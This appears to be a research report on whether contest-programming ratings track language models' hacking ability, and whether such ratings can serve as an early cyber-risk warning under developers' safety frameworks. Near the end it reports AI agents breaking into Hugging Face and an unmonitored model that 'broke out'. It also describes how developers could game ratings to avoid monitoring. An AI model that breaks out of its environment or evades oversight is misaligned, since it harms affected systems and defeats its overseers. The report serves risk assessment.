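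Another problem is that DeepSeek and Google used different protocols to rate V4 Pro and Opus 4.6. DeepSeek's rating of V4 Pro is 854 points above Google's rating of Opus 4.6, partly because DeepSeek allowed ten submissions and Google allowed one. V4 Pro is still very likely the better contest programmer, though perhaps by much less than 854 points. In the comparisons above, ratings of the same model under different protocols differ by at most 361 points (for GPT-5), and V4 Pro also solved more of Vals AI's contest problems than Opus 4.6 did.

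A faulty setup could also have produced a low score. CAISI ran V4 Pro on its own servers with the settings DeepSeek recommends, and checked the setup by reproducing DeepSeek's published result on a science test. This makes a basic error unlikely, but it doesn't prove that the agent scaffold suited V4 Pro.

V4 Pro looks better on short tasks in AISI's comparison of open and closed models. With five attempts per model at each of 70 tasks, it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. It did worse on The Last Ones, where it completed fewer steps on average over ten runs than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best hacking models even when it was new.

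AISI considers the range result weaker evidence because AISI has few ranges. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the security skill for a particular step or because it can't carry out a long plan. V4 Pro's PortBench score makes the second explanation plausible, since PortBench involves long software tasks and no hacking. AISI did little to tune its setup for open models, so it probably slightly underestimated V4 Pro.

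Although V4 Pro led on DeepSeek's contest test, it therefore trailed the best models of its time on three different sets of security tests, by an amount that depends on the test. Later evidence has not reversed this gap. CAISI's July report repeats the 32% figure and lists GLM-5.2, another Chinese open model, at 39%.

### One scale for every task

CAISI combines its results with a method from educational testing called item response theory. In an exam, students differ in ability and questions differ in difficulty, and the pattern of right and wrong answers can be used to estimate both. CAISI treats each model as a student and each benchmark task as a question:

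1. It collects the results of 35 models on the tasks from 16 benchmarks.
2. It gives each model a capability and each task a difficulty.
3. It finds the values that best fit the results, giving equal weight to five domains: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

CAISI publishes model scores on a scale where each 400-point increase multiplies the odds of completing a task by ten, as in the Elo formula. The tasks include security challenges and science questions instead of contest problems, and the scores are not contest ratings because no human competitors fix the scale. CAISI put GPT-5.5 at 1260, Opus 4.6 at 999, V4 Pro at 800 and GPT-5.4 mini at 749. On a task that V4 Pro has a 50% chance of completing, the formula gives Opus 4.6 a 76% chance and GPT-5.5 a 93% chance.

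The same formula can estimate missing results. If the difficulty of each CTF challenge has already been estimated from other models' results, a model's results on a subset of the challenges are enough to estimate its capability. The formula then gives the model's chance of solving each challenge it did not attempt. CAISI used item response theory to estimate V4 Pro's 32% this way.

CAISI chose this version of the method for its simplicity and "strong predictive performance". That performance is evidence for a link between contests and hacking, because a single capability could not predict results in five domains well if the domains had little to do with each other. But the formula also assumes that a model with higher capability has the better chance on every task, which a skeptic would dispute. It therefore favors Opus 4.6 over V4 Pro even in mathematics. In CAISI's results, V4 Pro was ahead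 on four of the nine tests, including all three in mathematics and one in science.

CAISI has since fitted a separate scale for cyber tasks. In its July report, GLM-5.2 was similar to GPT-5.2 (December 2025) in overall capability and to Opus 4.6 (February 2026) in cyber capability. A general score would have been a decent guide to GLM-5.2's cyber capability, with an error of about two months.

### The case for a general factor

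The evidence for a general capability factor is strong. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analyzed 156 models' scores on ten widely used benchmarks and found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variance. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) put the figure at 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that the factor accounted for about half of the variance in a larger and more varied collection.

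If two tests each share a fraction $f$ of their variance with the general factor, and nothing else connects them, the correlation between them is also $f$. These studies therefore suggest a typical correlation between 0.5 and 0.9. This fits a separate analysis by Epoch AI, in which the median rank correlation between pairs of benchmarks was 0.73. The median was only a little lower for pairs from different categories, such as mathematics and coding (0.68), than for pairs from the same category (0.79).

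A correlation of 0.73 would be useful but far from decisive, because scores on one test would account for only about 53% of the variance in scores on the other (the square of 0.73). Some pairs of benchmarks are much less closely related. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* found a correlation of 0.04 between HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, and MMLU-Pro, a test of difficult general knowledge. The paper required only five models for each pair of benchmarks, so this result may be partly chance.

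Contest scores and security scores also rise together within a single company's models. On LiveCodeBench Pro, Google's Gemini 3 Pro is rated 2439 and its successor 2887. DeepSeek's ratings rose from 2386 for V3.2 to 3206 for V4 Pro, though on different contests. In CAISI's December table, DeepSeek's Cybench score rose from 16.7% for R1 to 35.5% for an update of R1 four months later, then to 40.0% for V3.1. Mathematics scores in CAISI's tests rose over the same three models, from 58.3% to 73.3% and 77.6% on one test. AISI's estimate of the doubling time for cyber time horizons before Mythos Preview doesn't depend on any one model, since it stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when AISI left out each model in turn.

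### What a shared time trend can hide

Two abilities that both improve every year will be correlated across models from different years, even if they have nothing else in common. Children's shoe sizes and vocabularies are correlated because both grow with age, but among seven-year-olds, the child with the biggest feet may not know the most words.

The size of the effect depends on how far apart the models' release dates are. Let $T$ be the spread in scores (the standard deviation) that comes from release dates, $S$ the spread among models of the same date, and $w$ the correlation between the two abilities among models of the same date. If the ratio of $T$ to $S$ is the same for both tests, the correlation across all the models is

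$$r = \frac{T^2 + wS^2}{T^2 + S^2}$$

Contest ratings have risen by about 900 points a year since GPT-4. Suppose that models of the same date typically differ by 300 points, and that scores on a hacking test behave in proportion. The correlation would then be:

| Release dates spread over | No link at the same date ($w=0$) | Moderate link at the same date ($w=0.5$) |
|---|---|---|
| Three years | 0.87 | 0.94 |
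| Three months | 0.04 | 0.52 |

Over three years, the correlation is very high whether or not contest skill is connected with hacking skill at a given date. The correlations in the two cases, 0.87 and 0.94, are too close for a small sample to distinguish. Over three months, they differ greatly.

Epoch AI gives the same warning about its own figures. Its data on METR's time horizons run from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5, and models that far apart will rank in the same order on nearly any benchmark. Another benchmark in its collection covers only models released since December 2024, so its ranking can more easily differ from those of other benchmarks.

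In CAISI's December table, the correlation between mathematics and security scores depends largely on one old model. The table has no contest ratings, and the closest measure it includes is mathematics, with scores for seven models. Across all seven, the rank correlation between the OTIS-AIME mathematics test and CVE-Bench is 0.36. DeepSeek-R1, the oldest, ranked last on both. Excluding R1 lowers that correlation to −0.03 and the correlation between OTIS-AIME and Cybench from 0.45 to 0.12. With CAISI's other mathematics test, the correlations also fall when R1 is excluded, to just below zero.

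These low figures don't rule out a link. Models from the same six months have more similar abilities, so random errors in their scores affect their ranking more. There are also only six models. But the fall does show that most of the correlation in this small sample came from one model being older and weaker than the rest.

Whether to remove the time trend depends on the comparison. Someone predicting whether next year's models will be better at hacking than this year's can keep it. But the trend gives almost no help in choosing between two models released in the same month, and a correlation calculated across several years would make the person choosing far too confident.

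### A second dimension, and "Claudiness"

Epoch AI looked for what remains after removing the general factor. It used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models. The method then finds a second weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures the most of the remaining variation.

The second component separated agent tasks from mathematics and vision. Its largest positive weights were on a simulated office job, two tests of operating a computer, and a factory-building game. Its weights were negative on two vision tests and on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. Epoch AI called the component "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all from Anthropic and the five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI, including GPT-5 and o4-mini.

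Hacking is an agent task, so one might expect Claude models to do better on security tests than their contest results suggest. Several results are consistent with this. Of the seven models CAISI tested, Claude Opus 4 came second to last on both mathematics tests but first on CVE-Bench. Google gave Opus 4.6 a lower Codeforces rating than Gemini 3 Pro. In *Systematic Capability Benchmarking of Frontier Large Language Models for Offensive Cyber Tasks*, Claude 4.5 Opus beat Gemini 3 Pro, although Gemini had solved more of Vals AI's contest problems (86.4% to 83.7%).

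Other results don't fit this pattern well. GPT-5 was among the least Claude-like models in Epoch AI's analysis but had by far the highest Cybench score in CAISI's table. GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.8 by 22 percentage points on CTF-Archive-Diamond. The second component was only borderline significant, and Epoch AI had to estimate many missing scores to calculate it.

The contrast may also be fading. By September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 had the two highest scores on Vals AI's contest problems, and Claude Opus 5 was fourth. Earlier Claude models' weaker contest results may have reflected Anthropic's priorities at the time more than a lasting trade-off between contests and agent work.

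Earlier studies also disagree about the number of factors. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a study by Burnell and colleagues that found three, including a "Reasoning" factor linked to mathematics. That factor correlated at 0.51 with a separate "Comprehension" factor, so the two abilities were related but far from identical.

Hacking may not be a single ability either. In CAISI's July report, GPT-5.5 scored higher than Claude Mythos Preview on CTF challenges (70.5% to 65.6%) but much lower on ExploitBench (40.7% to 57.2%). Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of them about building exploits, and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend and GPT-5.5 two or three months ahead. Because the two models rank in opposite orders on CTF challenges and ExploitBench, a contest rating that correctly predicted their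 order on one would be wrong about the other.

A high contest pass rate does not mean a model can carry out the most dangerous stage of exploitation, running arbitrary code. Kimi K3, a Chinese model from July 2026, solved 87.2% of Vals AI's contest problems, slightly more than GPT-5.5. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 scored 32% overall on ExploitBench's 41 flaws but never managed to run arbitrary code, while the best hacking models did so on an average of 20 flaws. On The Last Ones, a 32-step cyber range, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best US models. It is still capable at hacking, since it completed the whole range in one of ten attempts.

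### Why scores might rise together

Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the general factor. In the "deep" explanation, models have one underlying ability, and anything that improves it makes them better at everything. In the "contingent" explanation, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and rich developers work on all of them at once. Both explanations predict that scores rise together, but only the contingent one predicts that an ability would fall behind if a developer neglected it.

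Epoch AI sees Claudiness as a little evidence for the contingent explanation, and V4 Pro's results also point toward it. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that the company first trained separate expert models for domains such as mathematics, coding and agent tasks, then trained the final model to imitate more than ten of them. Training abilities separately can easily leave some stronger than others. *DeepSeek-V3.2* lists more than 50,000 search tasks and nearly 25,000 software tasks in the previous generation's agent training, but no security category.

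That doesn't establish why V4 Pro did worse at hacking. Its rivals may have had more security training, better training for long tasks of every kind, or more computing power. The deep explanation could also be mostly right, if DeepSeek trained V4 Pro so thoroughly on contest-style problems that its contest rating is a poor measure of its underlying ability.

To determine how closely the two skills are related among models of similar age, one evaluator would have to run the same contest problems and security tests, with the same budgets, on many models released within a few months of each other. If the true correlation were 0.5, the study would need about 30 models to have an 80% chance of distinguishing it from zero.

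## Does training on contest problems make a model better at security work?

Contest training may make a model slightly better at security work, but published experiments that test this directly are hard to find. In the closest available experiment, training on 9,800 contest problems raised three models' contest scores by 2.4 to 4.1 percentage points, while their scores on fixing real software bugs changed by one point or less. Training on CTF challenges has a much clearer effect, adding 11 points to one model's CTF score. At least one leading model seems to have gained its hacking skill from broader training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work, and outsiders can't tell how much contest problems contributed.

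### The experiment that would settle it

Developers teach contest skills largely through reinforcement learning (RL). The model attempts each problem several times, a program tests the attempts, and training makes the better ones more likely in future. Separating the effect of contest problems from everything else that changes between models would take an experiment with four steps:

1. Make three copies of one model.
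2. Give the first copy further RL on contest problems and the second the same amount of RL on other tasks. Leave the third unchanged.
3. Check on new contests that the first copy has become a better contest programmer.
4. Test all three on finding flaws, building exploits and attacking networks, with the same scaffold and budget.

Comparing the first copy with the third would show whether contest training helps, and comparing it with the second would show whether other RL helps just as much.

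Mehta and Chen (2026), in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super*, used a similar design for other kinds of training. They trained five copies of an NVIDIA model with RL, each on one kind of task, such as repairing software or answering questions about documents, and compared each copy with the original under identical conditions. On a test with 600 office-automation tasks, the margin of error on a gain was about 3.5 points either way. Reducing it to one point would take about 12 times as many tasks, and CyberGym, one of the larger security tests, has only 1,507. Security tests could therefore easily miss a small benefit from contest training.

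### OpenAI's reasoning models

The best-known evidence that contest skill and practical skill improve together dates from February 2025. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* compares four OpenAI models on contests and on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems:

| Model | Contest rating | Gain on SWE-bench Verified over the model above |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 808 | – |
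| o1-preview | 1258 | 8.1 points |
| o1 | 1673 | 8.6 points |
| o3 (early version) | 2724 | 22.8 points |

OpenAI concluded that better reasoning helps with practical software work as well as with contests. That is plausible, but these results can't show that contest training caused the gains. OpenAI used more reinforcement learning for o1 than for o1-preview, and far more computing power for o3 than for o1, but didn't separate the effect of contest problems from everything else. Tool training also differed, since o1 could run code and check its own programs, while OpenAI had not trained o1-preview to run code or edit files.

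Practical gains didn't closely follow the ratings either. On HackerRank Astra, a set of 65 software projects, o1-preview solved 10 percentage points more than GPT-4o, and its contest rating was 450 points higher. o1's rating was 415 points higher than o1-preview's, but it solved only 3 percentage points more, or about two projects.

OpenAI made its olympiad model, o1-ioi, by continuing o1's RL with an emphasis on hard programming problems, which raised its rating 134 points over o1's. Running both models on the same security tasks would have come close to the ideal experiment described above, but the paper gives only contest results for o1-ioi.

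### Before and after contest training

NVIDIA came closer with *Nemotron-Cascade*. It trained three small models in stages, one subject at a time, and tested them after every stage. The difference between one test and the next therefore estimates what each subject added. The contest score below is the share of problems solved on LiveCodeBench v6, and each range covers the three models:

| Training stage, in order | Change in contest score | Change on SWE-bench Verified |
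|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | −0.3 to +2.2 | +0.1 to +2.3 |
| Contest problems | +2.4 to +4.1 | −0.1 to +1.0 |
| Repairing software | −0.4 to +0.4 | +3.5 to +5.6 |

The last two training stages, on contest problems and software repair, each mostly improved the skill they trained and had almost no effect on the other. For two of the three models, mathematics training raised the repair score more than contest training did, though mathematics came first, when gains may have been easier to make.

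There are several reasons not to apply this result directly to hacking. NVIDIA ran no security test. Its repair test used a fixed procedure that located the relevant files, prompted the model for a patch and checked it, so the model never had to explore a system by itself. After training, the models had contest ratings between about 1740 and 1932, and contest training might affect a model rated 3000 differently. NVIDIA also removed interactive problems from the training set because its automatic grader couldn't handle them, and those are the contest problems that most resemble probing an unfamiliar system.

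Other studies disagree about how far this kind of training carries over:

- *Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning* (2025) found that RL on mathematics and RL on code each improved both subjects. It credits better reasoning, and mentions the handling of boundary cases as a likely benefit of training on code. Boundary cases matter in security too.
- *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) found that mathematics training helped with puzzles but often made models worse at coding. Code training lowered a base model's scores in most other subjects, partly because the model began to give its answers in a format that the graders couldn't read.
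- *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that mathematics, code and science benefited from RL in other subjects, while logic, simulation and tables improved mainly through their own training. It suggests that RL brings out knowledge a model already has from its earlier training.

If that last explanation is right, contest training could help a model use what it has read about common flaws, but would do little for techniques it has rarely seen. In October 2026, *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* still described the extent of transfer as actively debated.

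### Learning to use tools and finish long tasks

A model trained only to write contest solutions may get no practice using tools to work through a task. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a model whose developers first concentrated on difficult reasoning problems. When they gave it and a rival base model from the Qwen family the same introductory training as agents, their model did substantially worse on most agent tests. Adding examples of tool use to its earlier training closed much of the gap.

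*Nemotron-Cascade 2* shows that a model can be better than another at contest problems but much worse at practical software work. NVIDIA's model scored 439 points on the 2025 informatics olympiad, against 349 for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which is of similar size. But it scored 50.2% on SWE-bench Verified, against Qwen's 69.2%, and 21.1% on a test of command-line work, against Qwen's 40.5%. The two models had different initial training, so contest practice was not the only difference between them. NVIDIA concluded that its model needed better initial training and more RL on agent tasks.

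The way RL works helps explain why tool use doesn't appear automatically. Suppose a model makes $G$ attempts at a task, each attempt passes with probability $q$, and the grader gives no partial credit. The chance that all the attempts get the same grade is

$$q^G+(1-q)^G$$

When every attempt at a task fails, no attempt is better than the others, so the model learns nothing. With eight attempts, this happens 43% of the time if each attempt has a 10% chance of success, and 92% of the time if each has a 1% chance. A behavior that never occurs can't be rewarded. In *Graph Is the Verifier* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter coding model that received RL on detecting vulnerabilities, without first seeing examples of tool use, never called a tool during training. A copy that had first seen such examples averaged 16.6 turns per attempt and kept improving.

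Contest training can include tool use, as it did for o3, which runs and checks its own programs. Training with tools would teach some useful habits, but the tasks would still be short and come with complete instructions.

Training on longer practical tasks seems to carry over better. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) used RL to train the model Kimi K2.7 Code on 1,700 tasks in real code repositories and on the command line. Its scores rose by 4.7 to 20.0 points on all six outside tests. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which includes some security tasks among many others, its score rose from 67.4% to 82.0%. Before this training, the model's failed attempts were usually close to correct. On one of the tests, the median failed attempt passed 86% of the checks for the new feature. After training, the model was better at keeping track of every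 requirement and at writing tests that could expose its own mistakes. Mehta and colleagues conclude that it had learned a way of finishing work rather than new facts about programming. They also cite an earlier experiment by their group in which training on office work, with no programming tasks, raised a model's score on software problems from 20.5% to 26.3%.

Both studies come from Surge AI, which built the training tasks and has an interest in showing that they work. Even so, Mehta and Chen's results are uneven enough that we should be wary of guessing what will transfer. The copy they trained on software repair gained 5.2 points on one set of software problems and lost 0.5 on another. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, it gained 6.3 points in a scaffold it had trained with, but only 1.6 in a different one. A copy trained to answer questions about PDF documents gained 8.0 points on office automation,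 but it also broke the rules of those tasks more often. Contest training might likewise help with some part of security work that looks nothing like a contest.

### Where hacking skill comes from

Security skill could come from general improvement or from practice on security tasks, and there is evidence for both.

The main example of general improvement is Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic did not train the model on security tasks, and its security skills came from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous behavior. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), a report from Anthropic's own researchers, calls the improvement a "step-change" over earlier leading models. The researchers were most worried by the model's ability both to turn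 flaws into the building blocks of an exploit and to combine those blocks into a complete attack.

If Anthropic's account is accurate, a model can become excellent at hacking without dedicated security practice. But the account does not separate the effects of coding, reasoning and autonomy, so contest problems could have contributed a lot or almost nothing. A model given no security exercises may also have been trained on thousands of exploits and CTF write-ups from the web. DeepSeek V4 Pro has an excellent contest rating but much weaker security results, which suggests that contest-style reasoning is not enough by itself.

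Other developers do train for security directly. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes RL in which an agent receives a real project and a known bug and must construct an input that triggers it. The examples come from OSS-Fuzz, a service that tests open-source software and has found tens of thousands of confirmed bugs. A large C or C++ program may crash in dozens of ways, so the grader compares the type and location of each crash with those of the intended flaw. This is nearly the same task as CyberGym, except that the agent can also run the program. A high CyberGym score could therefore reflect direct practice at least as much as general coding ability.

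OpenAI has also treated security practice as separate from contest training. For the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, it trained a version of its open model further on CTF challenges, then tested it to learn how capable someone else might be able to make the model.

In *Cyber-Zero*, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) give the clearest measurements of what such practice adds. They collected 6,188 CTF write-ups, leaving out the competitions they planned to use as tests. One language model then acted as the contestant while another simulated the computer, using the write-up to invent realistic replies to each command. This produced 9,464 training examples without any real targets. After training on them, Qwen3-32B solved 108 of 323 CTF challenges (33.4%), up from 71 (22.0%). Most of the challenges it solved were still easy ones, but it solved 26 of the 192 university-level challenges,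 up from 9.

Zhuo and colleagues also tested SWE-agent-LM-32B, a model trained to repair software. It solved 12.7% of the challenges, compared with 23.2% for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a general model from the same family. A smaller version of SWE-agent-LM solved none because it could no longer follow basic instructions. After the same CTF training, the two 32B models scored 26.3% and 27.9%, so the earlier training in software repair gave no visible advantage.

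That result is discouraging for contest training, since software repair resembles security work more than contests do. It is not conclusive, because the comparison leaves out the coding version of Qwen2.5 from which the repair model was built. The repair model's developers also trained it to imitate examples, and Mehta and colleagues cite two studies in which RL carried over to new tasks better than imitation did. RL on contest problems might therefore do less damage and more good.

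### Contest programmers as hackers

A contributor to *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026), who has played CTFs since 2014, says that CTF skills "transfer directly to defending real systems". A CTF challenge is often a flaw that a researcher found in a real product and rebuilt in a safe environment for others to exploit.

This evidence is about practising security and does not show whether contest programmers have an advantage when they take it up. Comparing them with other programmers would not settle this, because people who enjoy difficult technical puzzles may do well at both activities without either improving the other. A fair test would randomly assign beginners to contest practice or another programming course, then teach both groups security and compare their progress. Even if contest practice clearly helped people, it might not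 help models, which can already write correct code quickly and may lack different skills than human beginners do.

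## Can a contest rating give early warning of cyber risk?

A developer can treat a jump in a model's contest rating as a sign that fuller security tests are due, but a low rating doesn't show that a model is safe. Ratings give hardly any further warning for the best models of late 2026, because these models are already near the top of the human scale. Developers base their formal decisions on security tests and expert judgement. Even a perfect measure of hacking skill would leave out much of the risk, which also depends on who can use a model, what it costs to run and what safeguards are in place.

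### What safety frameworks measure

In September 2023, Anthropic became the first AI company to publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks from its models. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* counts 11 other companies that have since adopted similar safety frameworks, which also served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) explains that in these frameworks, developers specify dangerous capabilities in advance and connect test results to decisions about development and release.

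OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for cyber capability, "High" and "Critical". A model reaches "High" if it removes the bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks. It could do this by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model that reaches "High", and also during development if the model reaches "Critical".

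OpenAI uses two kinds of evidence to decide whether a model has reached a threshold. The first is automated tests, each with a score that OpenAI has chosen in advance as a warning sign. The second is slower work that checks the automated results, such as attacks by human experts or tests by outside organisations. OpenAI describes the automated tests as proxies, so a contest rating could in principle be one of them. But *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review, points out that the framework gives almost no detail about the tests, so readers have to look for that detail in the reports published with each model.

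In practice, OpenAI has relied on security results. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27% on a CTF test in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% three months later. OpenAI then began planning as though every new model could reach High. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company concluded in August, based on a few days of internal tests and expert assessments, that it could not rule out Critical for Astra. The announcement mentions advances in agentic coding and cybersecurity, but no contest rating. OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical on September 1, after more tests. By then it was already rewriting its safety framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

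General benchmarks have a clearer role at Anthropic. *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)*, a summary of the company's policy, lists cyber among the risks that Anthropic assesses. If a new model is "significantly more capable" than those in the last risk report, Anthropic must publish a discussion of how this changes the analysis. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic's evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview included an index that combines many benchmarks through item response theory. Such an index can show that a model is much more capable than earlier ones, but not whether it improved at hacking or at something harmless.

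The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also affects what developers assess. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices fit the code and California's law. The framework has risk tiers specifically for cyber offence.

### The rating as a screening test

A screening test is a quick test that decides which models get a more thorough one. Suppose a government office uses contest ratings this way and sends every model rated at least 3000 for full security tests. A false alarm occurs when one of those models turns out not to be dangerous, and a miss occurs when a dangerous model is rated too low to be sent for testing.

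The numbers below are invented to show how the choice of cut-off affects these errors. Of 100 models, 20 are dangerous:

| Cut-off rating | Models sent for full tests | Dangerous models found | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2600 | 59 | 19 | 1 | 40 |
| 2800 | 44 | 18 | 2 | 26 |
| 3000 | 32 | 16 | 4 | 16 |
| 3200 | 16 | 10 | 10 | 6 |

With a cut-off of 3000, the screen finds 80% of the dangerous models (its recall), and half of its alarms are correct (its precision). OpenAI wants both to be high for its own tests. Moving the cut-off usually raises one and lowers the other.

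Lowering the cut-off from 3000 to 2800 finds two more dangerous models and requires 12 more full tests, so it is worthwhile if finding one dangerous model is worth more than six tests. It seems to be worth far more. Twelve attempts on Zero Energy would cost about $2,000, based on the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's attempts. The severe harms that OpenAI's framework is meant to prevent start at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The $2,000 excludes staff time and the five months AISI spent building the range, but once a range exists, it makes little sense to skip models with middling ratings to save money.

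Changing the protocol can have the same effect as changing the cut-off. If the office switched from ten attempts to one, and this lowered every rating by 200 points, a cut-off of 3000 would catch only the models that used to be rated 3200 or more. Misses would rise from 4 to 10 even though no model had changed. DeepSeek-V4-Pro would fall below that line on its High effort setting (2919) and above it on Max (3206).

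The office would therefore have to use the same protocol for every model, preferably with each model at its strongest settings. OpenAI similarly tests capabilities with the highest settings, the best available scaffolds and a version of the model that rarely refuses. It still treats the result as a lower bound, because someone may later find a better way to use the model.

A low rating also becomes less reassuring as dangerous models become more common. Let $b$ be the share of all models that are dangerous, $s$ the share of dangerous models that the screen catches, and $f$ the share of harmless models that set off a false alarm. The chance that a model below the cut-off is dangerous is

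$$\frac{b(1-s)}{b(1-s)+(1-b)(1-f)}$$

In the example, with a cut-off of 3000, $b$ is 0.2, $s$ is 0.8 and $f$ is 0.2, so the chance is about 6%. If 80% of models were dangerous and the screen's error rates stayed the same, the chance would be 50%.

A rating cut-off can lead to both kinds of error with real models. A cut-off of 3000 would have flagged DeepSeek V4 Pro and cleared Claude Sonnet 4.5, even though Sonnet 4.5 got further through AISI's simulated network.

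### Why use contests for the first check?

A developer can run the same contest problems on every checkpoint (a saved copy of a model partway through training). This avoids many of the difficulties of comparing ratings from different companies, because the problems, tools and number of attempts stay the same. A sudden rise in the rating would be a good reason to run the next round of security tests sooner.

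Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) has already used Chatbot Arena ratings to forecast agents' scores on Cybench and two other benchmarks. These ratings come from people's votes on which of two chatbots gave the better answer. The researchers first predicted a model's rating from its release date, then its benchmark score from the rating. A contest rating could replace the chatbot rating in the second step, though it would probably predict progress between generations better than differences between models of the same age.

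Contest tests are also safer to run. They need an isolated place to run the model's programs, but no internet connection or target to attack. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI paused research runs in which models could execute code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that many runs were still on hold in mid-August while the company moved them to more secure systems. Contest tests are also less likely to trigger a model's cyber safeguards, so outsiders can measure a contest rating even if they can't get a public version of the model to attempt an exploit.

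Some security tests are clearly cheap enough to run often, which weakens the cost argument for using contests instead. Sperisen and colleagues ran all their CTF challenges for less than $20, whereas one pass through *LiveCodeBench Pro* with o4-mini-high cost about $200, although the tasks differ in number and length. A developer that can run such security tests safely has little reason to infer hacking skill from contests.

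The warning must also come early enough to act on. If ratings kept rising at their average pace of about 900 points a year, they would rise by 375 points in the five months AISI needed to build Zero Energy. To have a similar test ready in time, an office would have to set its cut-off at least 375 points below the rating at which models become dangerous. It doesn't know that rating, which, judging by V4 Pro and Sonnet 4.5, seems to differ from one developer's models to another's.

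### The blind spots of a single number

Developers are having a similar argument about pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before RL. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits, based on loss and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they got better at understanding and monitoring AI behavior. Anthropic's chief science officer replied in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), calling loss an excellent research tool but citing three drawbacks to using it as the basis for a limit.

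oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news article, summarizes them. Loss misses the gains from RL, developers can change the number through their choices about training and test format, and a limit could push them towards more RL, which may be more dangerous. As an example of the first drawback, Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares GPT-4o with o3. The two had roughly the same loss, but their scores on a general capability index were 127 and 149.

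A contest rating would have clearly shown that gain, since OpenAI rated GPT-4o at 808 and an early version of o3 at 2724. Ratings can therefore show one kind of improvement that loss does not. But RL on security tasks could make a model much better at hacking without changing its contest rating at all.

Any single number also becomes less reliable when something valuable depends on it. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) support limits on loss as one measure among several but warn that developers could game them. Their example is a hypothetical model that is extremely capable but never uses the letter "Z". It would predict ordinary text poorly, so its high loss would make it look weak.

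Developers currently like to publish high contest ratings, so false alarms are probably a bigger problem than developers deliberately keeping ratings low. That could change if a high rating brought burdensome obligations, such as monitoring. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute of the activity it covers. A company that wanted to avoid a burden like this could leave contest problems out of training, or report a rating based on one attempt at low effort.

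A missed warning can leave a dangerous model without safeguards. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke out, because the company had underestimated what it could do. OpenAI did not blame a contest rating, but an office that skipped closer inspection of models with low ratings could make the same kind of mistake.

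At the top of the scale, a rating cut-off would give little useful warning because leading models would always trigger it. Gemini 3 Deep Think reached 3455 in February 2026, six months before OpenAI warned about Astra, so a cut-off of 3000 or even 3400 would already have flagged a leading model. Raising it to 3600 would not help much, since one very hard problem can move a rating by 140 points. A rating could still help to sort weaker models, but with a good scaffold, some of those can find serious flaws.

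### From capability to risk

Capability is what a model can do under favorable conditions, while risk also depends on how likely someone is to use the model to cause harm and how bad the harm would be. If a cheap open model became good enough for routine break-ins, attacks could become more common even if the best model became no more skilled.

A simple example shows why price matters. Suppose an attacker has $4,000 and can choose between two models:

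| Model (illustrative) | Cost per attempt | Chance of success | Attempts | Expected break-ins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | $400 | 90% | 10 | 9 |
| Weak | $4 | 5% | 1,000 | 50 |

The weak model does more damage if the attacker has many equally useful targets and failed attempts have no consequences. Only the strong model is dangerous against a single hardened target that the weak model can never break into. OpenAI's High threshold covers the first case, since it concerns the scale of attacks, while its Critical threshold is mostly about the second.

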